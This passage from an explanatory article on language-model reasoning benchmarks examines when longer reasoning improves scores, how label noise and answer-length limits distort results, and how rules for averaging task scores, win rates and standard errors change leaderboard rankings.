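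The three tasks with large gains consist of many steps that are easy on their own, so small changes in per-step reliability can change the score a lot. If a counting problem takes 50 steps and a single slip spoils the answer, GPT-4o's 6.5 percent corresponds to getting each step right 94.7 percent of the time, and o3-mini's 90 percent corresponds to 99.8 percent. A model that writes down a running total and checks it could close that gap without any new kind of ability.

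Each sarcasm question requires only three judgements. If these are independent, GPT-4o judged about 73 percent of the replies correctly and o3-mini about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Why the gains are so uneven

The labels for the three tasks without gains come at least partly from human opinion. The sarcasm labels come from Reddit users who marked their own replies as sarcastic, so a sarcastic reply without the marker counts as sincere. The caption labels come from votes, and the labels for some of the causal questions are based on how 25 people answered.

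Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between a good model and a worse one. Suppose 20 percent of the labels on a yes/no task are wrong, and the label errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes. A model that is right 90 percent of the time then scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent, and one that is right 60 percent of the time scores 56 percent, so a true gap of 30 points becomes 18. In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. Such noise could hide an improvement on Causal Understanding, but it couldn't turn an improvement on sarcasm into a loss of 14.5 points unless more than half of the labels were wrong, which would make the factor negative.

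Tasks with strict logical answers can also have labeling errors. *HyperLogic* cites an audit of FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, that found mistakes in 42.5 percent of the formal translations. Correcting the labels changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Three leading models of 2026 all scored between 84.5 and 86 percent on FOLIO, and most of their remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the test.

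Missing knowledge is another possible explanation, as it was for o1's small gains on the common-sense tasks in Sys2Bench. Judging by its name, o3-mini is probably smaller than GPT-4o, and it may have learned less about how people joke online.

Medicine is a useful case here because it demands a lot of knowledge and some medical tests accept open-ended answers. HealthBench grades replies to health questions against lists of criteria. On its hard subset, thinking added only 0.85 points to the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). Medical training then raised the score of a thinking version of the model by 27.68 points and that of a non-thinking version by 18.92, which increased the advantage of thinking to 9.61 points.

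Medical facts don't seem to have been the main thing the model lacked. In the non-thinking version, the score for context awareness rose from 8.95 to 36.22 and the score for completeness from 21.41 to 45.79, as the model learned what a good answer contains, such as a question about a detail the patient left out. This suggests that thinking helps once training has shown a model what to think about, but the evidence is weaker because the two versions were trained separately. The pattern also reversed on four multiple-choice medical tests, where the non-thinking version gained up to 2.49 points and narrowed the gap slightly, while the thinking version barely changed.

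This suggests that training is a large part of the explanation. Developers train reasoning models mainly on problems whose answers a program can grade. Counting, arithmetic and scheduling problems are of this kind, but no program can grade a joke. o3-mini may therefore have improved on the kinds of problems it practiced in training, regardless of how long its answers were.

*ReSyn* (2026) tested whether practice on artificial problems carries over to new tasks. A model of about 7 billion parameters initially did worse on Extra Hard than a program that always gives each task's most common answer. Training it on automatically generated reasoning environments raised its score to 14.29 percent, a relative gain of about 27 percent. The practice did carry over, but the gain of about three points is far smaller than the differences between o3-mini and GPT-4o.

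Part of any gain on Extra Hard may also come from more replies ending with an answer the scorer can read. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.9 percent, and the scorer found no answer in 42.9 percent of its replies. About 14 percent of the rest were correct.

Comparing two models, as Sys2Bench does with GPT-4o and o1, can't separate these causes. A better experiment keeps the model fixed and changes how much it writes.

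### One model, with more and less reasoning

In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 35 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. They prompted each model in three ways: asking for only the answer, stating only the problem, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, on nine of the benchmarks.

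| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Answer only | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems | 24.5 | 97.7 | +73 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8.4 | 74.1 | +66 |
| ContextHub, deductive part | Formal logic | 20.7 | 41.5 | +21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed | 44.7 | 55.1 | +10 |
| FOLIO | Logic in everyday language | 43.3 | 48.6 | +5 |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3 |
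| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 65.6 | 65.4 | 0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 75.5 | 72.5 | −3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.9 | 24.8 | −9 |

The order resembles the one in Extra Hard, but here the model is the same throughout. It also agrees with earlier studies cited by Xia and colleagues, which found large gains on mathematics and small or negative ones on recalling facts. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25 percent, the reasoning steps removed whatever advantage the model had when it answered immediately. A small model that lacks the relevant scientific knowledge can reason its way from a good guess to a wrong answer, though reasoning may still help on some science questions.

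Xia and colleagues also found that two models can respond in opposite ways to the same benchmark. Averaged over all 15 benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 17.5 points for a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. A category's gain therefore depends on the model as well as the category.

#### The trouble with switching reasoning off

Studies that use a "non-thinking" setting as their baseline may understate what reasoning adds, because newer models often reason without being asked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B has a thinking mode that users can switch off. With thinking off, it wrote 1,895 tokens on average when given a plain question and scored 83.5 percent. When the prompt asked for steps, it wrote 1,703 tokens and scored 83.3 percent. The benefit of reasoning shows only in comparison with the 73.7 percent it scored when it had to give the answer alone.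 *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examines the same problem with Gemma, Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

#### Predicting when reasoning will help

Since the benefit varies, Xia and colleagues tried to predict it from the first 64 tokens of an answer. At each token they measured the entropy, the model's uncertainty about what comes next:

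H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a 99 percent chance and the other 1 percent, H is 0.06. On tasks where step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, entropy tended to fall over the first 64 tokens. On the other tasks, it more often rose or fluctuated.

Their rule is to prompt for step-by-step reasoning if entropy clearly falls, prompt for only the answer if it clearly rises, and otherwise leave the prompt unchanged. The more the entropy fluctuates, the stronger a trend has to be to count. They chose one way of answering for each benchmark, based on 50 of its examples. On the four ordinary models, this cut token use by 37 to 55 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rule selected answer-only prompts for CommonsenseQA,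 PIQA and StrategyQA, and step-by-step reasoning for FOLIO.

They also report versions that choose how to answer each question and beat constant step-by-step reasoning on most of the models. These versions do save tokens, but their accuracy figures overstate what a user would get because they depend on knowing the correct answers. Whenever the rule picked one of the longer ways of answering, the model also produced an answer-only reply, and they used the correct label to decide which of the two counted. This added 1.7 to 4.9 points on the four models they examined. A substitute that didn't use the label recovered at most 15 percent of that gain on three of the models and lowered accuracy slightly on the fourth.

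#### Formal tasks and spelling tasks

Newer studies that switch thinking on and off show a similar pattern at the two extremes. *LiveFMBench* (2026) asks models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Thinking improved every model on every measure, with relative gains of 19 to about 2,466 percent. The upper figure is less dramatic than it looks, since it is equivalent to a rise from 1 percent to about 26 percent. The gains tended to be larger on problems from 2025 than on older ones, which makes it less likely that the models were recalling solutions.

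Thinking did not help with tasks on individual characters in *SyntaxBench* (2026). With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent without thinking and 81.9 percent with it, and it also scored higher without thinking when the prompt had four examples. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. The paper attributes these results to long reasoning making the answer format vary, which lowers scores on tasks with little room for improvement. It also argues that thinking helps a model explicitly trained to reason, because DeepSeek-R1-32B scored above 99 percent on two of the tasks. But that model always thinks, so it has no score without thinking for comparison.

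#### How much is enough

Running a model at several effort levels shows how much reasoning is useful, which an on/off comparison can't. *ArgGYM* (2026) did this with several Gemini models, using rule-based reasoning problems in which a conclusion holds until a stronger argument defeats it. A program checks the answers. Averaging all the reported scores gives about 19 percent at low effort, 34 at medium and 32 at high for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 21, 33 and 34 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of the gain came from moving from low to medium effort.

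In *HyperLogic*, all seven models ran at their highest setting, and the relationship between answer length and accuracy differed among them. On the hardest third of the items, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote 11,900 when right and 26,400 when wrong. Each model decides how long to go on, so these figures can't show how longer answers would have affected accuracy. A model may give a short wrong answer because it didn't notice a difficulty, or a long one because it noticed the difficulty but couldn't resolve it.

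Some of the reasoning was wasted. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 wrote an estimated 6,400 and 6,800 tokens, respectively, after drafting a complete answer, much of it rechecking. In 99 of its 585 runs, GLM-5.3 reached its 131,000-token limit without giving a readable answer.

### General365: hard reasoning without hard knowledge

If some categories don't gain from longer reasoning because models lack the knowledge they require, a suite that needs only school knowledge should show gains in nearly every category. General365 is close to such a suite. Liu and colleagues collected 365 original problems and used a language model to draft variations on each. Human reviewers kept three variations per problem, for a total of 1,460 problems including the originals.

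One of the problems lines up five people, A to E, from the youngest on the left to the oldest on the right. A is from Morocco, and the fourth person from the right is from South Africa. A stands next to B, and C next to D. E is older than A, and D is five years older than B. Two of the people are twelve, and an adult is 35, which is sixteen less than the ages of the other four combined. The solver has to multiply together all the ages that C could have:

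1. D is to the right of B and E is to the right of A, so A and B take the two places on the left. The second place belongs to the South African, so A is first and B is second.
2. The four other ages add up to 51. Two of them are 12, so the remaining two add up to 27.
3. Those two can't be 13 and 14. B would then be 12, and nobody would be 17. One of them must be under 12, so the order of ages is a younger child, 12, 12, someone older, and 35.
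4. B is therefore 12, D is 17 and A is 10.
5. C stands next to D, in third or fifth place, and is either 12 or 35. The product is 420.

The puzzle has several other clues, about shoes and clothes, that don't affect the result.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models released up to early 2026. Two model families include both a chat and a thinking version, which are a closer match than GPT-4o and o3-mini. The table shows how many points each thinking version gained over its chat version.

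| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy | +25.8 | +7.5 |
| Implicit information | +22.7 | +11.9 |
| Spatial and temporal | +19.0 | +18.2 |
| Probability and uncertainty | +18.2 | +5.7 |
| Complex constraints | +16.4 | +7.4 |
| Branching and enumeration | +15.6 | +9.0 |
| Recursion and backtracking | +14.6 | +8.6 |
| Semantic interference | +12.1 | −1.5 |
| Overall | +17.3 | +8.7 |

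Thinking helped in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so the benefit isn't limited to mathematics. The gain was smallest in both families for semantic interference, where problems set rules that go against common sense or include misleading information. Writing more text gives a model more chances to check a rule, but also to follow misleading information.

The other gains are less consistent in size. Optimal strategy shows the largest gain for DeepSeek and one of the smallest for Qwen. Liu and colleagues single out implicit information, where clues are hidden, as the category in which reasoning models excel. They compare Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8 percent with the DeepSeek chat model's 29.6 percent, so the 39.2-point gap reflects every other difference between the two companies' models as well as the effect of reasoning. The gap between DeepSeek's own reasoning and chat models is 22.7 points.

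A later chat model can also beat an earlier reasoning model. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-Max scored 48.5 percent, while o3-mini, which did very well on counting and arithmetic in Extra Hard, scored 44.4 percent and wrote more than 18,000 tokens per answer.

General365 can't show whether longer reasoning helps with humour or sarcasm, because its problems all have definite answers. Of the 365 original problems, 238 ask for a number, 46 for a choice among options and 81 for a short text. GPT-4.1 marks the multiple-choice and short-text answers. Liu and colleagues checked 1,460 scoring decisions by hand and found 99.6 percent correct, so bad marking is unlikely to explain the low scores.

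Liu and colleagues also claim that General365 is more varied than Extra Hard. For each problem, they found the most similar other problem and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how alike the two solutions were, from 0 to 5. General365 averaged 2.16 and Extra Hard 4.80. Part of the gap comes from how the benchmarks were built and compared. Extra Hard uses one template for many of its 200-question tasks, while Liu and colleagues report checking variety on their original problems, without the variations that keep the same core reasoning. The result still affects how to interpret gains on Extra Hard, because a model can gain 80 points on a 200-question task by learning the one skill its template requires.

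### Where the failures of 2025 stand

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but became saturated within months. Extra Hard is also approaching saturation. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, averages 74.4 percent on the suite, compared with 19.3 percent for the previous generation's Gemma 3 27B without thinking.

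The jump isn't due to thinking alone, since the smaller Gemma 4 models score much lower, with the 12-billion-parameter version at 53.0 percent and the smallest at 21.9. The average also doesn't show which tasks improved. Gemma 4 31B could average 74.4 percent while doing no better than o3-mini on causal questions, captions and sarcasm, if it scored about 81 percent on the other 20 tasks.

| Failure in the 2025 studies | Result then | Position now |
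|---|---|---|
| Counting, arithmetic and scheduling in Extra Hard | GPT-4o: 0 to 6.5 percent | Closed: o3-mini already reached 68.5 to 90 percent |
| Blocksworld | Best conventional model: 52.1 percent | Closed for standard problems: o1 reached 99.2 percent |
| Calendar Plan | GPT-4o-mini: below 30 percent | Mostly closed: o1 reached 90 percent |
| Trip Plan | o1: 58.3 percent | Open: only results from 2024 models |
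| 2×2 Rubik's Cube | 0.6 percent at best | Open without code; easy with code |
| Sarcasm, cartoon captions | o3-mini: 24 and 16 percent | Open: suite averages don't show them |

The Blocksworld result doesn't extend to every kind of formal planning. A Stanford database of test results still lists PlanBench, the planning suite by Valmeekam and colleagues, as not saturated. The entry pools 11,076 items and the results of 42 systems without dating them, so old models may account for the low scores. PlanBench also tests more than whether a model can produce one valid plan. GPT-5-mini's success on standard planning tasks, reported earlier, is the better guide to how newer models perform on those tasks.

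It is harder to tell whether trip planning gains from longer reasoning. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 requests for trips of two to four days in Philadelphia, each with six to ten preferences about things like food, price and hotels. Even when the prompt contained only places that already matched the preferences, only about 60 percent of the plans passed all the checks, and the routes were 15 to 38 percent longer than necessary. Although the benchmark is from 2026, it tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models of their generation. Its more lasting finding is that the models' routes improved mainly when the prompt described in words which places were near each other, so much of their apparent spatial reasoning came from reading those descriptions.

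The Rubik's Cube scores also come from 2024 models, and a score on this task would mean something different now. A 2×2 cube has 3,674,160 positions, all within 11 turns of the solution, so a model that can write and run a short program can search them. It is still unclear whether a model can keep track of the stickers in text alone. The closest newer evidence comes from General365's spatial and temporal problems, where thinking added 18 to 19 points in both families, but the best model still got only 57.6 percent.

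Code has its limits too, as the hard version of *HyperLogic* shows. Its 100 logic problems average about 8,700 Chinese characters and have too many interlocking possibilities for a model to list in its answer. Seven leading models of 2026, all at their highest reasoning setting, got between 3 and 15.6 percent right without tools. When they could write and run code, their scores rose by 16.7 to 40.1 points. The best, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.7 percent, and 57.0 with a library built for this kind of problem. Five of the seven models did better with the library and two did worse. The computer can do all the searching, but the model still has to translate a long story into exact rules.

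## Combining many task scores into one

To rank models on a leaderboard, the makers of a suite have to combine 11 or 23 task scores into one number per model, and the rule they choose can change which model comes first.

### Questions, tasks or categories

The simplest rule pools all the questions and reports the share that the model answered correctly. If task *i* has n<sub>i</sub> questions and the model's accuracy on it is a<sub>i</sub>, this "micro average" is

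Σ n<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ n<sub>i</sub>

The "macro average" gives each of the *T* tasks the same weight, whatever its size:

Σ a<sub>i</sub> ÷ T

A third option is to average the tasks within each category first and then average the category results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, scores on three real tests of very different sizes. The last two rows apply the two formulas.

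| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Average over questions | | 69.1 | 68.4 |
| Average over tests | | 74.8 | 75.9 |

Galleon ranks first when scores are averaged over all questions, because MATH supplies 65 percent of them. Dreadnought ranks first when each benchmark counts equally, which raises HumanEval's share of the average from 2 percent to a third. In BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the choice of average hardly matters because 22 of the 23 tasks have 200 questions each. DeepSeek R1 averages 34.9 percent over questions and 35.2 percent over tasks.

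Averaging by category matters more in Sys2Bench, which has four planning tasks and one logic task, ProntoQA. o1 averages 74.8 percent over the eleven tasks and 77.3 over the five categories. The second method raises ProntoQA's weight from 9 to 20 percent and lowers each planning task's from 9 to 5 percent, so o1's failure on the Rubik's Cube, a planning task, lowers its average less. o1-mini rises from 62.8 to 67.4, which shrinks o1's lead from 12 points to 10. Without the cube, which every model failed, averaging by category would lower o1's score from 82.3 to 81.4.

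Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, explains in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* how it calculates version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each get 25 percent of the weight, and the nine tests in these categories get between 5 and 15 percent each. One of the science tests, CritPt, has 40 problems and a weight of 10 percent, so each problem is worth 0.25 percent of the index. The 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience share 15 percent, so one CritPt problem counts as much as fifty of them.

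Scaling also acts as a hidden weight. One of the knowledge-work tests produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess, and the company converts it to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points is then worth 5 points out of 100 on that test. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 10 points, with no change in the models or the official weights.

Giving each of the four categories a quarter of the score treats them as equally important, but a user with a particular job in mind may disagree. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in real work. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30 percent of the weight to multi-step knowledge work and 25 percent to business knowledge.

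### The harmonic mean and the lowest scores

All of these averages let a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. The harmonic mean largely prevents this:

T ÷ Σ (1 ÷ a<sub>i</sub>)

A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 has an ordinary average of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, uses this example to explain its choice of the harmonic mean, although it gives that mean as 50.6.

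Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for Extra Hard because they wanted to measure reasoning that is consistently good across tasks. They argue that an ordinary average can overstate the ability of a model that excels on a few tasks and fails on others. A single zero would make the harmonic mean zero, so they add 1 to every score before calculating it.

This rule reverses the order of two of their models. The table combines the published task scores in five ways.

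| Rule | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions | 34.9 | 23.9 |
| Average over tasks | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Median task | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| Tasks on which the model scored higher (one tie) | 16 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean of the scores plus 1 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

R1 scored zero on two tasks, Object Properties and Temporal Sequences. Adding 1 to each score means each zero contributes 1 ÷ 1 = 1 to the sum in the harmonic mean's denominator. R1's score of 75.5 on BoardgameQA contributes 1 ÷ 76.5, or 0.013. The whole sum is 3.37, so the two zeros account for 59 percent of it. R1's 1.5 percent on Geometric Shapes accounts for another 12 percent, and the remaining 20 tasks together account for 29 percent. Raising both zeros to 10 would increase R1's harmonic mean from 6.8 to 14.9 but its ordinary average by less than a point.

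When a model scores near zero on a task, a single answer can greatly change its harmonic mean. Flash got one of 200 questions right on Temporal Sequences, a score of 0.5 percent. If it had missed that question, its harmonic mean would have been 8.6. If R1 had got one question right on each of the two tasks where it scored zero, its harmonic mean would have been 8.5. Changing three answers out of 4,520 would therefore have brought the models almost level, though their ordinary averages are about eleven points apart.

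The 1 is also arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would put R1 ahead, at 27.2 to 25.4.

#### Low scores that come from length limits

Some of the task scores that most affect the combined result may have little to do with reasoning. R1 scored below chance on four tasks (Geometric Shapes, Object Properties, Shuffled Objects and Zebra Puzzles), and most of the below-chance scores in the suite came from answers that hit the output limit. The results table doesn't distinguish these failures from a lack of ability, and the harmonic mean magnifies their effect.

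When Kazemi and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemini model, they dealt with this problem by replacing every score below chance with the chance score, but they did not do so for the headline figures. The same correction would raise R1's headline figure to 9.7 and Flash's to 10.0, nearly a tie. It wouldn't change R1's zero on Temporal Sequences, where guessing also scores zero, so that zero could have either cause.

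Kazemi and colleagues also publish a smaller version of the suite, with 20 questions per task. Because the tasks are so small, they average the score over questions. On this version, R1 scores 37.2 and Flash scores 27.0.

#### When the choice of mean matters

The choice of mean usually affects rankings much less than this. In *ATLAS*, switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved each of the 26 models by at most three places. The geometric mean is the *T*-th root of the product of the *T* scores, and it falls between the other two. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, found shifts of up to ten places among 42 models, but the overall order stayed similar.

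*ATLAS* combines only three category scores, each of which is an average, so a failure on one task can't push any of them close to zero. Extra Hard applies the harmonic mean directly to 23 task scores, many of them near zero. The same rule would give o1 a Sys2Bench score of 14.7 with the Rubik's Cube task and 80.3 without it.

### Counting wins instead of points

An ordinary average treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other, even if one task is much easier to improve on. Rank-based rules use only the order of the models on each task. The most common is the win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. For model *i* among *m* models and *T* tasks, the usual formula is

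(1 ÷ m) × Σ<sub>j</sub> (tasks on which *i* beats *j*) ÷ T

Win rates don't reflect the size of each lead. They also change when someone adds a model to the comparison, as the forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) points out. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, then adds a fourth model, D.

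| Tasks | Order of the three models, best first | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

With three models compared in pairs on nine tasks, A wins 10 comparisons (6 against B and 4 against C), B also wins 10, and C wins 7. Adding a fourth model, D, breaks the tie between A and B. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed and A still beats B on six of the nine tasks.

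Comparing the models two at a time and letting the majority of tasks decide each pair would avoid this problem, but it can leave no overall winner. In the example, A beats B by 6 tasks to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

These are standard problems in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Zhang and Hardt treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule based only on the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

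- No single task determines the overall order.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of task rankings.

The win rate violates the third condition and majority comparison the fourth.

#### Diverse suites have fragile rankings

Arrow's theorem covers rankings, not averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested averages by experiment. They simulated replacing some of a task's answer labels with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order, which affects the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the mix of random labels across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

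On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which at the time combined six very different tests, the worst mixture reversed the order of 54 percent of pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, a set of similar language tests, it reversed 11 percent. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the easier it was to overturn the combined ranking. The correlation across the benchmarks was 0.96, though artificial benchmarks at the two extremes probably raise this figure. The worst case allowed nearly all the labels of some tasks to be random. When at least half the labels in every task had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13 percent.

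This is awkward for multi-category suites like Sys2Bench, because the variety that makes them useful also makes their overall rankings fragile. If every task ranked the models the same way, the overall ranking would be very stable, but a single task would show as much as the whole suite.

#### Resistance to gaming

The rules also differ in how easily a developer could game them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a suite's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. Using the scores of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, counted as 24 tasks, they found that the typical model would need 22 tasks under the win rate, 13 under the ordinary average, and 12 under the median or majority comparison.

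A likely reason is that learning a hard task can add 50 points or more to a model's total under averaging. Under the win rate, a model that already beats most of its rivals on that task can gain little more. The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model in first place on it and doesn't affect the others. Real training would probably help on related tasks too, so these counts may be too high.

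The win rate is therefore the hardest of the four rules to rig, but its order can change whenever someone adds a model.

#### Accuracy and cost together

Majority cycles become common when models are compared by majority vote across different kinds of measurement, such as accuracy and speed. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models this way on 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, using measures of accuracy and efficiency. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, because the most accurate model was also the slowest.

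Cycles were much rarer when the measures were alike. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent order, whereas one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so 81 percent of the time. When there is no consistent ranking, the paper recommends reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. A shortlist may suit comparisons of accuracy and price, where the best choice depends on the buyer.

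### How much of a gap is noise

A score on 100 questions would be somewhat different on another 100 of the same kind. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for an accuracy *a* (as a fraction) on *n* questions is

√(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

On the Game of 24 in Sys2Bench, o1-mini scored 77 percent and o1 scored 73 percent. If each model attempted 100 puzzles, as the whole-number scores suggest, the standard errors are 4.2 and 4.4 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(4.2² + 4.4²) = 6.1 points, so the 4-point gap is about two-thirds of one standard error. A 95 percent interval for the difference (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from o1-mini being 16 points better to its being 8 points worse.

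#### Paired comparison

That calculation ignores useful information if both models attempted the same puzzles. Puzzles that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better. A paired comparison takes the difference on each puzzle (1 if only o1-mini solved it, −1 if only o1 did, 0 otherwise) and calculates the standard error from those differences. Parashar and colleagues published only totals, so the table shows several splits that would fit them.

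| Solved only by o1-mini | Solved only by o1 | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 17 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first row is roughly what independent models would produce, and it gives the same standard error as before. The more the models agree, the smaller the standard error. But even in the last row, the gap could be due to chance. If each of the four puzzles was equally likely to go to either model, one of them would win all four one time in eight. A gap of four puzzles on this test is therefore too small to separate the two models at the usual 5 percent threshold.

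Miller recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and applies it to Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH with a standard error of 0.7, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points on the other two tests, but the standard errors are 2.1 and 1.7, so chance could explain either lead. Counting wins would favor Dreadnought by two tests to one, although only Galleon's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

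#### Repeated runs

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently the next time. Let *V* be the variance in the model's true success rate from question to question, and *W* the average variance of its repeated answers to one question. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its score is

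(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds, because it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes *W* with less compute than repeated sampling, but in Miller's example it triples *V* to 1/4. The questions are true/false, and a model that was right 60 percent of the time on a question becomes right every time, while one that was right 40 percent of the time becomes wrong every time. Repeating the questions cannot reduce this larger *V*.

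Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points between two models 80% of the time. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and about 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Many of the score gaps that people discuss are smaller.

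These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. General365's 1,460 problems come from 365 originals with three variations each. Treating all 1,460 as independent gives the best model's score of 62.8 percent a standard error of 1.3 points. If the model always got all four versions of a problem right or all four wrong, there would in effect be only 365 problems and the standard error would be 2.5 points. The actual standard error is between the two. The usual remedy is to calculate it from groups of related questions, and Miller found that this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Repeated answers to the same question also form a group.

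Many published comparisons don't account for any of this. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating these errors, notes that researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

#### Noise in the combined score

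Averaging many tasks reduces the noise from individual questions. R1's ordinary average on Extra Hard has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and its 10.8-point lead over Flash has a standard error below 1 point. If both models answered the same questions again, R1 would almost certainly still score higher.

However, R1's advantage varies widely across the 23 tasks, from +65.5 points on Object Counting to −36.5 on Zebra Puzzles. If we treat these tasks as a sample of all the reasoning tasks the suite could have included, the standard error of R1's lead rises to about 5 points. The lead is still probably real, but most of the uncertainty now comes from the choice of tasks, so adding more questions per task would hardly reduce it.

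### Whether to publish a single number

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. A single score is useful because few people can compare twenty models on nine tests at a glance. If a suite's makers don't combine the scores, readers will do it themselves, perhaps by looking only at the test they know. A rule fixed in advance also stops developers from advertising whichever category makes their model look best. And the combined score is less noisy than any of its parts, provided the rule is an ordinary average.

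However, a single score can hide the differences between tasks that a multi-category suite is built to measure. On the ten Sys2Bench tasks other than ProntoQA, GPT-4o-mini averages 37.6 percent with chain of thought, 40.2 with self-consistency and 42.6 with Tree of Thoughts. Tree of Thoughts would rank first on a leaderboard, but its whole advantage over chain of thought comes from the Game of 24 and bin packing, where it gained 29 and 22 points. Over the other eight tasks, its gains and losses cancel almost exactly. The ranking would not help someone choose a technique for a scheduling problem or a trivia question, and following it would mean paying for many times as many tokens.

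A single score is therefore more useful for ranking general-purpose models, which people use for many kinds of tasks, than for comparing techniques, which people can choose separately for each task. Even for models, it is safest when the task scores appear beside it and the ranking stays the same under a different rule for combining them. On Extra Hard, o3-mini leads R1 on both the harmonic mean and the average over questions, but the order of R1 and Flash depends on the rule. A reader who saw only their combined scores, 6.8 and 9.8, would not know that R1 did better on 16 of the 23 tasks.

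## Whether the categories measure different abilities

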